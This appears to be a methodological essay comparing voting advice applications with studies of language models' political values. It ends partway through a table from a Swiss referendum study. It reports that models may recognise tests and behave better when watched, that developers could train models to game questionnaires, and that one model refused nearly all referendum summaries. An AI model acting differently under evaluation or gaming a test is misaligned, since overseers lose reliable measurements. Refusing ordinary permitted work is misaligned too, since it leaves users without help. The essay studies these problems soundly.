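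The study gives the average distance between humans as 0.527, and 20 of the 22 models it lists individually were further than that from the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest, at 1.505. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.608 and the 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model at 0.410. The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the 12 models they list as closed-source were closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5 per cent of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

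A model can be close to the average without resembling a typical person, because hardly any person is exactly at the average. The distance from the average also doesn't show how varied a model's answers are, which Zhang and colleagues measured separately. In 11 of the models they highlight, the answers varied less than those of any national group in the survey.

Each model answered every question in 625 invented situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. The survey respondents answered without these situations, so some of the distance between the models and the people may come from the prompts. The published formula also doesn't subtract each respondent's own mean, so a habit of choosing high or low options can affect the result wherever the questions don't balance it out. The survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values, so a high score for "power"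 depends on how the researchers classified the questions.

### A different theory, and no human baseline

GYROval uses another theory, the Inglehart–Welzel map of cultures. Its two axes run from sacred to secular values and from obedience to emancipation. Didenko and colleagues point out that scores on these axes can't be converted into scores on Schwartz's values.

One study gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. A model's score on each axis is the share of its choices at the secular or emancipative end. The scenarios covered seven subjects and put the model in one of four roles, such as advising a person or judging someone else's behaviour. Across all models, the share was 57 per cent when the model acted as an agent and 80 per cent when it judged others. The models' ranking was more stable than their scores, at least at the extremes. Claude Sonnet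 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but the Russian model T-lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipation axis, depending on the role.

No humans answered these scenarios, so a score of 80 per cent can't show whether a model is more secular than people in any country. It can only be compared with other models' scores, and the order of the options could distort even that comparison. Among the 141 items whose direction Didenko and colleagues could identify automatically, the secular or emancipative option came second in 91.5 per cent, and the main test never reversed the order. A model that prefers the second option would therefore look secular and emancipated. The researchers report that a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have the details needed to judge how sensitive the pilot was.

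### Questions on which no party has a position

No manifesto covers whether an AI model should accept being shut down, and researchers cannot ask people the question in the same form as they ask the model. A person can say how important security is in her own life, but she cannot be switched off and restarted, so she can only say whether an AI system should accept it. Her answer is a view about how AI should behave. Comparing the model's answer with hers therefore tests whether the model meets other people's expectations rather than whether it shares their values.

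The developers' published rules are the closest equivalent to a party manifesto. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, forbids the model from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of its own. Researchers could determine each developer's position on a list of statements, much as Kieskompas does for parties. Several coders would independently read each developer's rules and cite the passages behind their answers, and the developer could then object and supply further evidence. If the rules don't cover a statement, the coders should record the position as missing rather than neutral, because a neutral position would count as a partial match.

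The statements would have to be specific. For example, "AI systems should accept being shut down" does not specify who gives the order or what happens to unfinished work. A developer may want its model to shut down when its own staff give the order, but not when someone who has stolen the model does. Coders would probably agree more about these separate cases, just as the students in Twente agreed more about Turkey than about "more powers".

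A close match between a model's answers and its developer's rules would show that the model gives the answers the company wants, which is unsurprising if the company trained it on those rules. Researchers therefore also need reference positions that the company did not write, such as other developers' rules, a survey of the public, or a Delphi panel that includes critics of the industry. If the panel's members still disagree after several rounds, researchers should publish the full range of their answers, because an average would present a compromise as the correct position when perhaps no member supports it.

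## Who is answering, and what they stand to gain

A VAA relies on its users to have opinions on the statements, to know what those opinions are, and to report them honestly. It can't check any of this, but it hardly needs to check honesty, because a voter who gives false answers only gets advice based on them, and so mainly misleads herself.

Some users want to match a party they already favour. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues describe a study that tracked how a representative sample of Danes used a VAA. Most focused on the party they already preferred, though many also explored others. If a VAA shows users their match while they are still answering, they can adjust their answers to stay close to a favourite. In *Improving candidate-based voting advice application design*, Isotalo therefore suggests turning this display off by default.

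Parties have more to gain from a false answer. Garzia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that VAAs affect turnout and vote choice, though the effects vary in size. If a recommendation can win votes, a party has a reason to give the answers that get it recommended to the most voters.

### Why mild answers pay

In the smartvote data from 2023, candidates who avoided the ends of the answer scale appeared more often among voters' top recommendations. To measure how much a party could gain this way, Berdoz and colleagues changed every "yes" from its candidates to "rather yes" and every "no" to "rather no", left other candidates' answers unchanged, and recalculated the recommendations. The party that gained most increased its share of the top places by 248 per cent. The average gain, weighted by the parties' votes, was 207 per cent.

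Much of this gain came from the Euclidean formula that smartvote used at the time. Suppose a voter answers ten questions with a plain "yes" or "no", and a candidate agrees with her on seven and disagrees on three. The table shows the distance between them if the candidate gives only strong answers or only mild ones.

| Candidate's answers | Euclidean distance | City-block distance |
|---|---|---|
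| Always "yes" or "no" | 173 | 300 |
| Always "rather yes" or "rather no" | 146 | 400 |

The mild answers bring the candidate closer under the Euclidean rule because squaring gives the three large disagreements so much weight. For a voter like this one, mild answers reduce the Euclidean distance unless the two are on the same side on more than 87.5 per cent of the questions. They reduce the city-block distance only if the two are on the same side on fewer than half.

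When Berdoz and colleagues repeated their simulation with city-block distance, the average gain fell to 46 per cent. Smartvote's change of formula in 2025 therefore also made mild answers less rewarding. Some advantage probably remains, because many voters choose mild answers themselves.

A candidate with some data about voters could do even better. Berdoz and colleagues used a computer search to find the answers that would put an invented candidate in as many voters' top recommendations as possible. This candidate reached more than half of voters in almost every canton. In Zurich, data from 1 per cent of voters was enough to reach 51.7 per cent of all voters.

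These simulations show that gaming would work, but not that anyone has done it. A candidate may choose "rather yes" because she has reservations, not because she wants the matching rule to recommend her to more voters.

### A documented case from Finland

The clearest documented case is from the 2019 Finnish parliamentary election, when all the Feminist Party's candidates gave nearly identical answers to the VAAs of the broadcaster Yle and the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. According to Isotalo, the party became the most prominent suggestion for users with left-wing and liberal views.

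Isotalo calls this strategy centralization. It helps a party when the VAA works out its party recommendations from the candidates' answers, because candidates with identical answers can dominate the results of voters with similar opinions. If the VAA recommends only individual candidates, a party does better when its candidates' answers vary, because almost any voter will then be close to at least one of them. The candidates of a small party may also agree with each other. Nearly identical answers to two whole questionnaires suggest coordination, but they don't show that the candidates misstated their views.

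Candidates can also leave awkward statements unanswered. Isotalo suggests deducting points for missing answers or using a matching rule that missing answers don't affect much. A VAA can remove the incentive for centralization by asking party headquarters for the party's position instead of calculating it from the candidates' answers.

### How builders keep parties honest

The simplest safeguard is to remove the mild options. For the Austrian election of September 2024, Wahlkabine sent each party 42 yes-or-no questions (wahlkabine.at, *Methodische Erläuterungen zur Umsetzung*, 2024). Berdoz and colleagues propose the same restriction for smartvote candidates, while voters would keep all four options. However, this restriction also prevents candidates from showing real reservations.

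Another safeguard is to make parties explain their answers. The Wahl-O-Mat began printing the parties' justifications in 2009, and bpb also lists them under each statement with the parties' answers. A rival or a journalist can easily spot an answer that contradicts the party's programme. The parties also answer a longer list of statements before the editors choose the final 38, so they can't know which answers will count.

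Published answers can also bind the people who give them. Ladner (2016), in *Politikwissenschaftliche Aspekte von Online-Wahlhilfen*, argues that voters can treat a candidate's smartvote answers as promises. Websites that track votes in parliament show whether she kept them, and voters can punish her at the next election if she didn't. Ladner also sees a drawback, because a member of parliament who has to keep 75 promises is less free to change her mind when she hears a better argument.

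Publicity can also influence the voters. Before the 2023 presidential election in Cyprus, candidates filled in a VAA on live television. Garzia and colleagues report that voters' answers afterwards moved closer to one candidate's, while the effects for the other candidates were mixed. The VAA treats voters' opinions as given, but here they partly depended on what a candidate had just said.

### Is a language model more like a voter or a party?

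A language model fills in the questionnaire in the voter's role, but its developer may have a stake in the result, as a party does. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* notes that in July 2025 the White House said AI systems must be "free from ideological bias". A company that sells to the government or wants to avoid regulation has a reason to want its model to score near the centre.

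A developer is also better able to get that score than a party is. A party submits one set of answers, while a developer can run a public questionnaire thousands of times before release and train the model until the result looks right. Training can change this kind of result, since consistency training eliminated one model's refusals on a test of even-handedness. The developer also has no promises to keep in parliament afterwards.

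The comparison between parties and AI developers has limits. A party has authority over its own position, so even an answer it chose for tactical reasons is an official statement that voters can hold it to. A developer doesn't write its model's answers one by one, and the model may give answers that the company dislikes. Companies' incentives may also differ, since one may prefer a model that never takes sides and another may advertise a model that states opinions.

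The published results also show little sign of successful gaming. All seven models in *Political Ideology Shifts* scored mostly in the left-libertarian part of the Political Compass Test, even when playing a wide range of characters, so any attempt by their developers to make them look centrist on this well-known test had failed. But these are older models with downloadable weights, and their developers may have cared less about the score than a company with a popular chatbot does now.

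A developer can train its model towards a better score without cheating. If it trains the model to treat both sides fairly, and the model also does so when it helps users write essays, the higher score is accurate. The score misleads only if the training changed the answers to the questionnaire and little else.

A developer therefore resembles a party in its incentives, but much less in its accountability. Researchers should assume that a developer might optimise for any questionnaire it can see, and should not treat a good score from the developer's own tests as independent evidence. Political science has had a milder form of this problem. Walgrave and colleagues point out that many of the researchers best placed to criticise VAAs had helped to build them.

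### One model, 200,000 characters

A voter tries to bring the same opinions to every statement, but a language model can answer as whatever character the prompt describes. *Political Ideology Shifts* tested how far this moves the results by giving seven models 200,000 short invented descriptions of people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker. Each model answered all 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in each role. The researchers then repeated this twice, first adding the label "right-authoritarian" to every description, then "left-libertarian" instead. This produced more than 260 million answers in total.

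Even without the labels, answers varied widely from character to character. Each of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters produced results covering between 14 and 35 per cent of the compass, and each of the three with 70 billion or more covered between 37 and 49 per cent.

The table shows how far the labels moved the average result of five of the models. Both axes run from –10 to 10, and a positive number means a move to the right or towards the authoritarian end.

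| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic axis | "Right-authoritarian": social axis | "Left-libertarian": economic axis | "Left-libertarian": social axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.59 | 1.36 | 2.83 | –0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.55 | 6.88 | –1.77 | –2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.52 | 3.71 | –0.74 | –0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.67 | 7.18 | –1.02 | –1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.20 | 6.87 | –0.90 | –1.89 |

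The large models moved much further towards the right-authoritarian corner than towards the left-libertarian one. They started on the left-libertarian side, so they had less room to move that way. Three of the four small models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, moved to the right on economics when the label was "left-libertarian". The word "libertarian", which in the United States often means support for free markets, may have caused this, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

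As expected, a model told to be right-authoritarian gives right-authoritarian answers. The results for ordinary descriptions are more relevant to a chatbot that remembers its users' jobs and interests. Characters connected with history gave answers further to the left than the model's average, and characters connected with business gave answers further to the right. Two of the propositions they disagreed on were about selling drinking water and treating land as a commodity. Some descriptions also contained political hints, such as an interest in anarcho-syndicalism, so profession alone may not explain the difference.

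GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern in a small check with 100 characters. The main results come from older models, and all of them come from forced choices in English. They show how far a role can move an answer on this test, but not whether a chatbot gives a historian and a manager different political information.

A careful study should first decide which respondent it is testing. A company's app adds its own system prompt, which researchers who connect to the model directly usually don't get, so they may be testing a respondent that the public never meets. The study can then repeat the questionnaire with the model playing each of a fixed set of characters, and report the spread of the answers along with the average, since left-wing and right-wing roles can cancel out.

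The spread depends on the characters, so studies that use different characters are harder to compare. When the researchers replaced their character descriptions with 20,000 from another collection, the general pattern remained but the exact distributions changed. If studies used the same published set, their results would be comparable, but developers could then train on that set.

### Questions the model has already read

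Voters normally see a VAA's statements for the first time when they answer them, but a language model's training data may include the statements many times, along with the parties' answers. The Political Compass Test has been online for years, and *Political Ideology Shifts* acknowledges that its models may have learned the propositions or typical responses to them. The paper's results for historians and managers could therefore partly reflect what the models had learned about this particular test.

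Publishing parties' answers helps keep the parties honest, but it makes this problem worse. The Wahl-O-Mat's lists show which parties agree with each statement and why. A model that reads them could learn which answers people associate with which party, though not which side to take. A model trained to avoid looking partisan could then avoid those answers on the published statements and still lean to one side on new ones. A model that remembers referendum results would cause a similar problem in a test that compares models with voters.

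Researchers can write new statements, or keep some secret, and compare a model's answers to them with its answers to published ones. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to 60 per cent of 40 published statements and 75 per cent of 40 new ones. That gap is only weak evidence that the model treats published statements differently. If both sets were drawn at random from the same pool, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 15 points about one time in seven. With 200 statements in each set, it would do so only about one time in 900.

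The new statements may also be easier for a left-winger to accept. To check this, researchers can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set came out. If the older model shows the same gap, the new statements are probably easier to accept. If only the newer model shows it, exposure to the published set is a more likely explanation, though the two models may also differ in their politics.

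VAAs have an advantage here, because their makers write new statements for every election. Statements written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, although the issues and many of the parties' positions may have been. But scores from different elections' statements aren't directly comparable. If the statements are kept secret instead, outsiders can't check whether they are fair, and a researcher who sends them to a company's servers has shown them to the company.

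### When the model recognises a test

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test, and in some experiments models behaved better when they recognised one. Most of this work concerned safety tests, such as staged opportunities to deceive someone or break a rule, so it doesn't show how often models do the same with questions about taxes or air traffic.

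A political questionnaire should be easy to recognise, though. Few users send a chatbot 38 policy statements in a row and demand a one-word answer to each. A model trained to be cautious about politics might respond more neutrally to a questionnaire than to a request for help with a speech.

Parties know that the public will read their answers. The builders of voting advice applications want this, because it discourages parties from giving answers they can't defend later. But a model's answers become less informative when it can detect that the public will read them, because nothing obliges the model to act on them later.

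Researchers can look for this effect by asking about the same issues in an ordinary setting. But comparing a multiple-choice answer with an essay changes the task as well as the setting, and earlier experiments have shown that the task alone can change the result. A cleaner comparison keeps the statement and options the same. In one version, the prompt contains only the statement and options. In the other, they come up in the middle of a conversation with a user who is filling in a VAA and asks what the chatbot would answer. This user should give no hint of her own politics, because the model may adapt its answers to them.

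If the answers differ between the two versions, the model is sensitive to the setting, but not necessarily because it recognised a test. If the answers match, the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Searching its written reasoning for remarks about testing can help, but a model may react to a test without mentioning it.

The more natural the conversation, the harder it is to turn the reply into an "agree" or "disagree" that researchers can compare with a party's answer. They may have to interpret each reply, as VAA makers do with manifestos.

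### A new model under the old name

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot at any time without changing the chatbot's name, so someone who repeats a published test six months later may be testing a different model. Parties also change their positions, but they usually do so at conferences and in manifestos, and VAA makers ask them again before each election.

Candidates occasionally cause a small version of this problem. Smartvote let some of them overwrite their first answers to a few questions. Berdoz and colleagues say this makes Smartvote less reproducible, because a voter who repeats the questionnaire with the same answers may get different advice.

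The two large Llama models in *Political Ideology Shifts* show how much an update can matter. Their spread was similar, with Llama 3.1 covering 49 per cent of the compass and Llama 3.3 covering 46 per cent. But Llama 3.1's results were more stable when the researchers reordered the answer options, with a score of 0.93 out of 1 compared with 0.80 for Llama 3.3. A reader who saw only the coverage figures might conclude that a study of Llama 3.1 still applied to Llama 3.3. These versions at least have different names, so readers can tell which one a study used.

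A study should record the exact model version, the test dates, the system prompt and the settings. Many companies offer versions fixed at a certain date, which researchers can use to repeat a test until the company withdraws them. Models with downloadable weights remain available as long as someone keeps a copy. But people gradually move on from any fixed version. Testing the current chatbot keeps the results relevant, but then nobody can repeat the test exactly.

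Tracking changes over time also conflicts with protecting against leaks. Researchers need to reuse statements to compare an old version with a new one, but reused statements may have entered the training data. They can replace half of the statements in each round and keep the other half for one more round. If the old version is still available, they can also give both versions the new statements on the same day, before either could have been trained on them. A difference between the two can't come from the choice of statements or from a leak, although a single round may still exaggerate it by chance.

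## What would show that a result is correct

Recording the exact model version lets others repeat a test, but a repeatable result can still be wrong. To show that a result is correct, researchers need a standard to compare it with. VAA makers have no obvious standard, because nobody knows which party a voter ought to choose. Stockinger, Maas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* that there is no agreed way to measure a VAA's accuracy. Researchers have used several substitutes for a standard, and each assumes something about how people vote or should vote.

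### Checking the advice against votes

Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel used past votes as their benchmark, comparing each party's share of the advice with its share of the vote. Wrong advice to individuals can cancel out in these totals, so other researchers compare the advice with each user's own choice of party.

Both versions assume that people know the parties' policies and vote on them. The first assumption is odd for a tool that should help people who don't know those policies. The second is often false, as Walgrave and colleagues point out. Suppose 40 out of 100 users vote out of habit or because they like a leader, and 10 of those happen to choose the party closest to their views. A VAA that matched everyone perfectly on policy would agree with only 70 of the 100 votes.

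Padilla and colleagues (2021), in *A normative set of criteria to increase political competence*, tried to get around this by testing a VAA only on issue voters, identified from their answers to extra questions. In Spain, EUVox, the VAA for the 2014 European election, put these users' preferred party first in only about 25 per cent of cases, and on average ranked it third. A rule that ignores the user's answers and gives everyone the same list, with the most popular party at the top, put the preferred party first in 28 per cent of cases, and on average ranked it 3.44.

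Padilla and colleagues call EUVox's performance close to random, which is too harsh. Their results cover ten parties, so a random ranking would put a voter's preferred party first 10 per cent of the time and give it an average rank of 5.5. The dumb rule also used each party's popularity, which EUVox didn't have. But the comparison exposes a weakness of the benchmark, since a list that is the same for everyone can beat a VAA while giving voters no information about their own views.

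EUVox's accuracy also differed between parties. Of the users it matched with the conservative Partido Popular, 71 per cent intended to vote for that party. For the Socialists, the figure was 21 per cent. Padilla and colleagues see no good justification for such gaps and suspect the VAA's method. The gap may also exist because several left-wing parties with similar programmes were competing for the same voters, so a small error could change the best match.

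Users would learn nothing from a VAA that always named the party they expected, so Padilla and colleagues use agreement with users' expectations only to rule out bad VAAs, not to choose between good ones. They also suggest asking users which party they would pick if only policy counted. This keeps voting habits and opinions of party leaders out of the comparison, but the answer still depends on how well users know the parties' policies.

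Votes that people cast after using a VAA are an even less suitable benchmark, because the advice may have influenced them. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found weaker effects in experiments than in other studies, but close agreement between advice and later votes could still mean that the advice was persuasive rather than accurate.

Other benchmarks don't require votes. The left-right benchmark in *A perfect match?* works only if a single scale captures what voters want from a party. Agreement between sources such as those Gatti compared supports a result only if the sources don't share errors, and when they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong.

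### Who decides what an election is about

Anyone who uses these benchmarks assumes that a VAA reports something that existed before the VAA was built. Fossen and van den Brink dispute this in *Electoral Dioramas* (2015). An election is too complicated to show in full, they argue, so a VAA has to leave most of it out. What it should keep depends on what the election is about, and parties and voters disagree about that. Choosing what to keep is therefore a political judgement, even if the VAA's makers record every answer and every party position perfectly.

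In 2006, a Dutch anarchist collective published a rival to the voting advice application StemWijzer called "stemijzer", or roughly "voting crowbar". It covered issues the mainstream applications had left out, such as NATO membership and free public transport. More accurate data on the parties could not have settled which questionnaire had the right issues. Both questionnaires also left out other reasons for choosing a party, such as its leaders or its record in office.

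Fossen and van den Brink compare a VAA to a diorama, a model scene in which somebody has arranged all the figures. They think many people mistake it for a mirror. The EU Profiler, for instance, showed users a map with the words "This is your place in the political landscape". Its makers included childcare subsidies and euthanasia because these came up in the campaign, although the European Parliament has little or no power over them. A user who thinks the map simply shows the political landscape as it is won't notice that its makers chose the issues.

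Fossen and van den Brink also question the work of Otjes and Louwerse, who tested whether VAA maps give a valid picture of the differences between parties. They argue convincingly that a voter has no reason to care about an axis just because it fits the parties' behaviour perfectly. But they go too far when they add that a poor fit is not in itself a compelling criticism of a VAA. A user who sees a party in the middle of an axis will probably think it moderate. If the party gave extreme answers in opposite directions, the map has misinformed her, whatever she thinks the election is about.

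Anderson and Fossen's *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory* and *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?* (2014) connect the design of VAAs to a dispute about democracy. Matching voters with parties by policy fits social choice theory, in which elections turn people's existing preferences into policy. On this view, the correct result is the party closest to the user's current opinions.

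Deliberative democrats believe that opinions should guide policy only after people have thought them through and considered other points of view, so they see little value in a perfect match with a hasty opinion. Agonists, who stress that any political order is open to challenge, worry more that citizens accept the list of issues they are given. Theorists also disagree about what representatives should do. Comparing policies makes sense if representatives are delegates who carry out voters' wishes. But if they are trustees who use their own judgement, voters need to know how competent and trustworthy they are, which most VAAs don't cover.

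Suppose a user changes her mind about a pension reform while filling in the questionnaire. A deliberative democrat may welcome this, but a researcher who uses the VAA as an opinion poll has to treat it as an error in the data. Anderson and Fossen suggest that this could be a reason not to use VAAs as measuring instruments. They don't say which theory of democracy is right, but they argue that a VAA can be fair to every party and still not be neutral, because its design favours one of these theories.

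### The builders' replies and the Lausanne Declaration

Some builders accept much of this criticism. Fossen and van den Brink quote the makers of Doe De Stemtest, who wanted users to read its advice as a profile of one important aspect of their choice. They also quote a developer of the Greek VAA Choose4Greece, who wrote that there is no single scientific result. Kieskompas does not recommend a party. In *Stimulating deliberative democracy through Voting Advice Applications*, Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026) tested argument summaries, which could help users think an issue through before they answer. But smartvote has described its recommendation as purely mathematical and politically neutral, which is the mirror view that Fossen and van den Brink criticise.

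The builders' most formal reply is the Lausanne Declaration on Voting Advice Applications, which came out of a workshop of some 30 political scientists in May 2013. Padilla and colleagues cite three of its rules. Builders should ideally make visible the assumption that agreement on issues measures how close a user is to a party. They should not design a VAA that systematically favours any party. And they should document the matching formula and explain it clearly to users.

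Fossen and van den Brink accept that the makers of a VAA respond to their objection if they explain what it leaves out and why. Such an explanation lets users reject the makers' assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are right.

Many builders also disclose less than the declaration asks. Stockinger and colleagues assessed seven European VAAs against the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The tools scored low on most requirements, and the researchers called for more openness about the values behind the tools and the subjectivity of their advice. The assessment used only public information, so some builders may have done more than they published. *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*, by Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues, describes the declaration as the only attempt so far to set quality standards for VAAs, but says it is now largely outdated,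 partly because of chatbots.

Padilla and colleagues developed the declaration into four criteria. First, a VAA should inform users about the issues, the parties' positions and its own limits. Second, it should compare and weight issues as users do. Third, its advice should bear some relation to the parties users expect. Fourth, its method should be open to inspection. The researchers find that most VAAs are transparent and informative, except about their own limits, but fail the second and third criteria. They blame this mainly on weighting all issues equally and using the same distance formula for every issue.

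One proposed remedy is an algorithm that learns the weights and distances from users. But if it learns them from the parties users intend to vote for, it may also learn to reproduce voting choices that have nothing to do with policy. Its advice would then match users' votes more closely without being better advice about policy.

### Testing answers without an answer key

Economists face a similar problem when they value a clean river, which has no market price. In a stated-preference survey, they ask people whether they would vote for a policy that costs their household a certain amount. Since the true value is unknown, they have developed other ways to judge the answers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these to language models.

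| Concept | Question about a survey of people | Question about a test of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Are the policy, its cost and the choice clear and believable? | Does the task ask what the researcher intends, or could the model be recalling a published study? |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers change in the direction that economic theory predicts? | Do answers depend on the things that should matter and on nothing else? |
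| Convergent validity | Do several measures of one value agree? | Do several prompts, formats and scoring rules lead to the same conclusion? |
| Criterion validity | Do people really pay what they said they would? | Does the model act in line with its answers? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the question format reward honesty? | Does the test reward flattering the user? |
| Consequentiality | Do people believe that the survey will have an effect? | Does the model change its behaviour when it thinks the stakes are real? |

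Theoretical and convergent validity are the two parts of construct validity, which asks whether answers relate to other things as they should.

Incentive compatibility and consequentiality are about a person's reasons to answer honestly. Suppose a household would pay up to $200 a year for cleaner water. If it believes a vote will decide on a policy costing it $150 a year, it has a reason to vote yes. If the survey instead asks for the most it would pay, it has a reason to name a lower sum in the hope of paying less. A language model has no budget to protect, so Alexander and Kling link incentive compatibility to sycophancy and consequentiality to whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They tested neither, and could not test criterion validity because the model never pays.

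### Six models vote on clean water

Alexander and Kling used a 2023 survey about water quality in three American river basins. They kept its wording but left out the published name of its water-quality scale, because the name might have helped a model recall the study. Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a policy. A person who offers less money for more clean water may just find the question difficult, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake.

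Each policy offered one of three levels of improvement in one of three areas: the household's own watershed, a watershed elsewhere, or the whole study region. The yearly tax, payable for five years, had ten levels between $20 and $3,000. Household income was $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI voted ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes. Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions for income and for the whole region before the second of two rounds.

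The most basic prediction is that support falls as the price rises. Two older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, failed this test. At an income of $75,000, Haiku voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was 4 per cent of the household's income. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time at the highest price, compared with 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price when the watershed was elsewhere, but supported improving the household's own watershed at almost any price.

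The models that always voted yes may not have valued the water highly. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked four of the models for the highest tax that a household with an income of $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, yet in the referendum it accepted a $3,000 tax for a poorer household. A tendency to say yes could explain this, and so could the order of the options. "No" always came first, and the researchers had not yet tried the reverse order.

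The remaining theoretical tests concerned the amount of improvement, the area and income. A policy that delivers everything another does and more should be worth at least as much, and the only exception was small enough to be noise. A watershed elsewhere was worth less than the household's own in all 33 comparisons that the researchers could score. The whole region contains the household's watershed, so improving the whole region should be worth at least as much as improving that watershed alone. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed all of these comparisons, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight. The value did not fall as income rose in any of 69 comparisons.

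These pass rates look better than they should. Many comparisons passed by default because the prices stopped at $3,000. Individual results are also noisy because there were only ten votes at each price.

The newest models did less well on convergent validity. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times those of the people in the original survey, and Terra's about six times. The human figures are in 2021 dollars, but inflation can't explain a gap of that size. The two models' values also rose more steeply with income. Between $35,000 and $75,000, their income elasticity was between 1.0 and 2.2, while surveys of people usually find an elasticity well below 1. At an elasticity of 2.2, a household with slightly more than twice the income would pay more than five times as much.

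Human answers aren't a perfect standard either. For all three improvements, people gave a slightly lower average value to the whole region than to their own watershed, although the region is about 25 times as large. The differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison is rough because the watersheds vary in size. Still, a model that copied these averages exactly would fail a strict test of coherence.

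### What coherence can show

Alexander and Kling conclude that passing these tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. One adviser might recommend spending up to 1.5 per cent of income on clean water and another up to 0.3 per cent. If both lowered the amount for distant rivers and smaller improvements, both would pass, although the first would value the water five times as highly as the second. A model could also have learned the rule of thumb of lowering the amount in these cases, or even the economists' tests, from its training text.

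Failing a test can be more informative than passing it. The Wahl-O-Mat statement "Air traffic should be taxed higher" doesn't give an amount. A researcher could ask a model about increases of 5, 20, 100 and 5,000 euros per ticket. If the model agreed with all of them, its agreement with the original statement would be weak evidence that it supports a reasonable tax on flying. If it accepted 5 and 100 euros but rejected 20, it would be hard to say what it favours. A supporter and an opponent of the tax could both pass this test, so the result doesn't depend on the researcher's politics.

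Contradictory answers don't prove that a respondent has no values, since people with strong views also contradict themselves, especially on unfamiliar questions. A contradiction is an error for an adviser, but in a study of a model's values it means that a single score or party match leaves out something important.

### Does the questionnaire create the opinion?

The objection that a VAA helps to create what it measures is in one respect weaker for a model than for a voter. A voter may remember the statements and the advice and change her mind for good. Answering a questionnaire doesn't normally change a model, and a new conversation can start without any trace of the old one. The questionnaire can have a lasting effect only indirectly, for example if the developer trains the model to get a better score.

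Fossen and van den Brink object to voting advice applications partly because the makers are advising people how to vote. This political objection also applies less to a researcher who only describes how a model answers 38 statements, since she isn't giving such advice. But if she publishes the result as the model's place in the political landscape, she has made the same kind of choice as the makers of the EU Profiler.

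In other respects the objection is stronger for a model. A voter has to choose a party anyway, and comparing parties helps her do that. A model has no vote, and the idea that its values consist of positions on a party map comes from the researcher. The answer format may also create a position the model didn't have. GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others until Khan and colleagues let it answer "No preference". When Haiku could reason before naming the highest acceptable tax, its answers were 2.8 times as high as when it had to give only a figure.

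Researchers can test whether the questionnaire created a position by changing the format. If a model takes the same side in a forced choice, in an open answer and when it may decline, the questionnaire probably didn't create that position. If the position appears in only one format, they should report it as a result of that format and not as one of the model's values. Even if all the formats agree, critics can still object that the researcher chose the issues.

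## Whether a model's answers predict what it does

A model that takes the same side in every answer format may still behave differently when given political work. Researchers can compare a voter's VAA result with their ballot. Barmettler tried something similar by having AI models answer the smartvote questionnaire and then "vote" on real Swiss referendums. Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals four times a year and receive an official booklet about each one.

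### A questionnaire and 48 referendums

Barmettler used 67 of smartvote's 75 questions from 2023, leaving out eight about dividing up a budget, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council. The members' six parties are, from left to right, the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the liberal FDP and the right-wing SVP. All 66 models were close together and to the left of the average member. On the main axis, the models differed less from each other than members of the same party did in most parties.

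Nine flagship models then received the official texts for 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and had to reply yes or no. Each text came in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and in three lengths, from a summary to the full booklet with both sides' arguments. The main results come from the German summaries and cover eight models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer on 98 per cent of those summaries.

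Barmettler calculated how each model's agreement with the parties changes from left to right. A correlation of –1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. On smartvote, the eight models averaged –0.77. On the referendums, where Barmettler compared the models' answers with the parties' official voting recommendations, they averaged +0.34, and five of the eight agreed most with the Centre. All eight correlations were higher on the referendums than on smartvote, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. The models agreed with the SP 4 percentage points more than with the Centre on smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

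A model's place on the smartvote axis also didn't predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the SP's recommendations or the SVP's (correlation –0.25, p = 0.55). Barmettler concludes that the left-wing bias found in earlier studies depends on the instrument.

Grok 4.20 voted no on 94 per cent of the proposals and Mistral Large on 83 per cent. Both rejected most proposals regardless of their political direction. Grok voted no on 91 per cent of those where yes was the progressive answer and 94 per cent of those where yes was the conservative one. For Mistral, the figures were 78 and 88 per cent.

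For some models, the language affected the answer more than the proposal did. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages, excluding refusals, and how often it voted yes in each language.

| Model | Same answer in all languages (%) | Yes in German (%) | Yes in French (%) | Yes in Italian (%) | Yes in Romansh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
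| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 |
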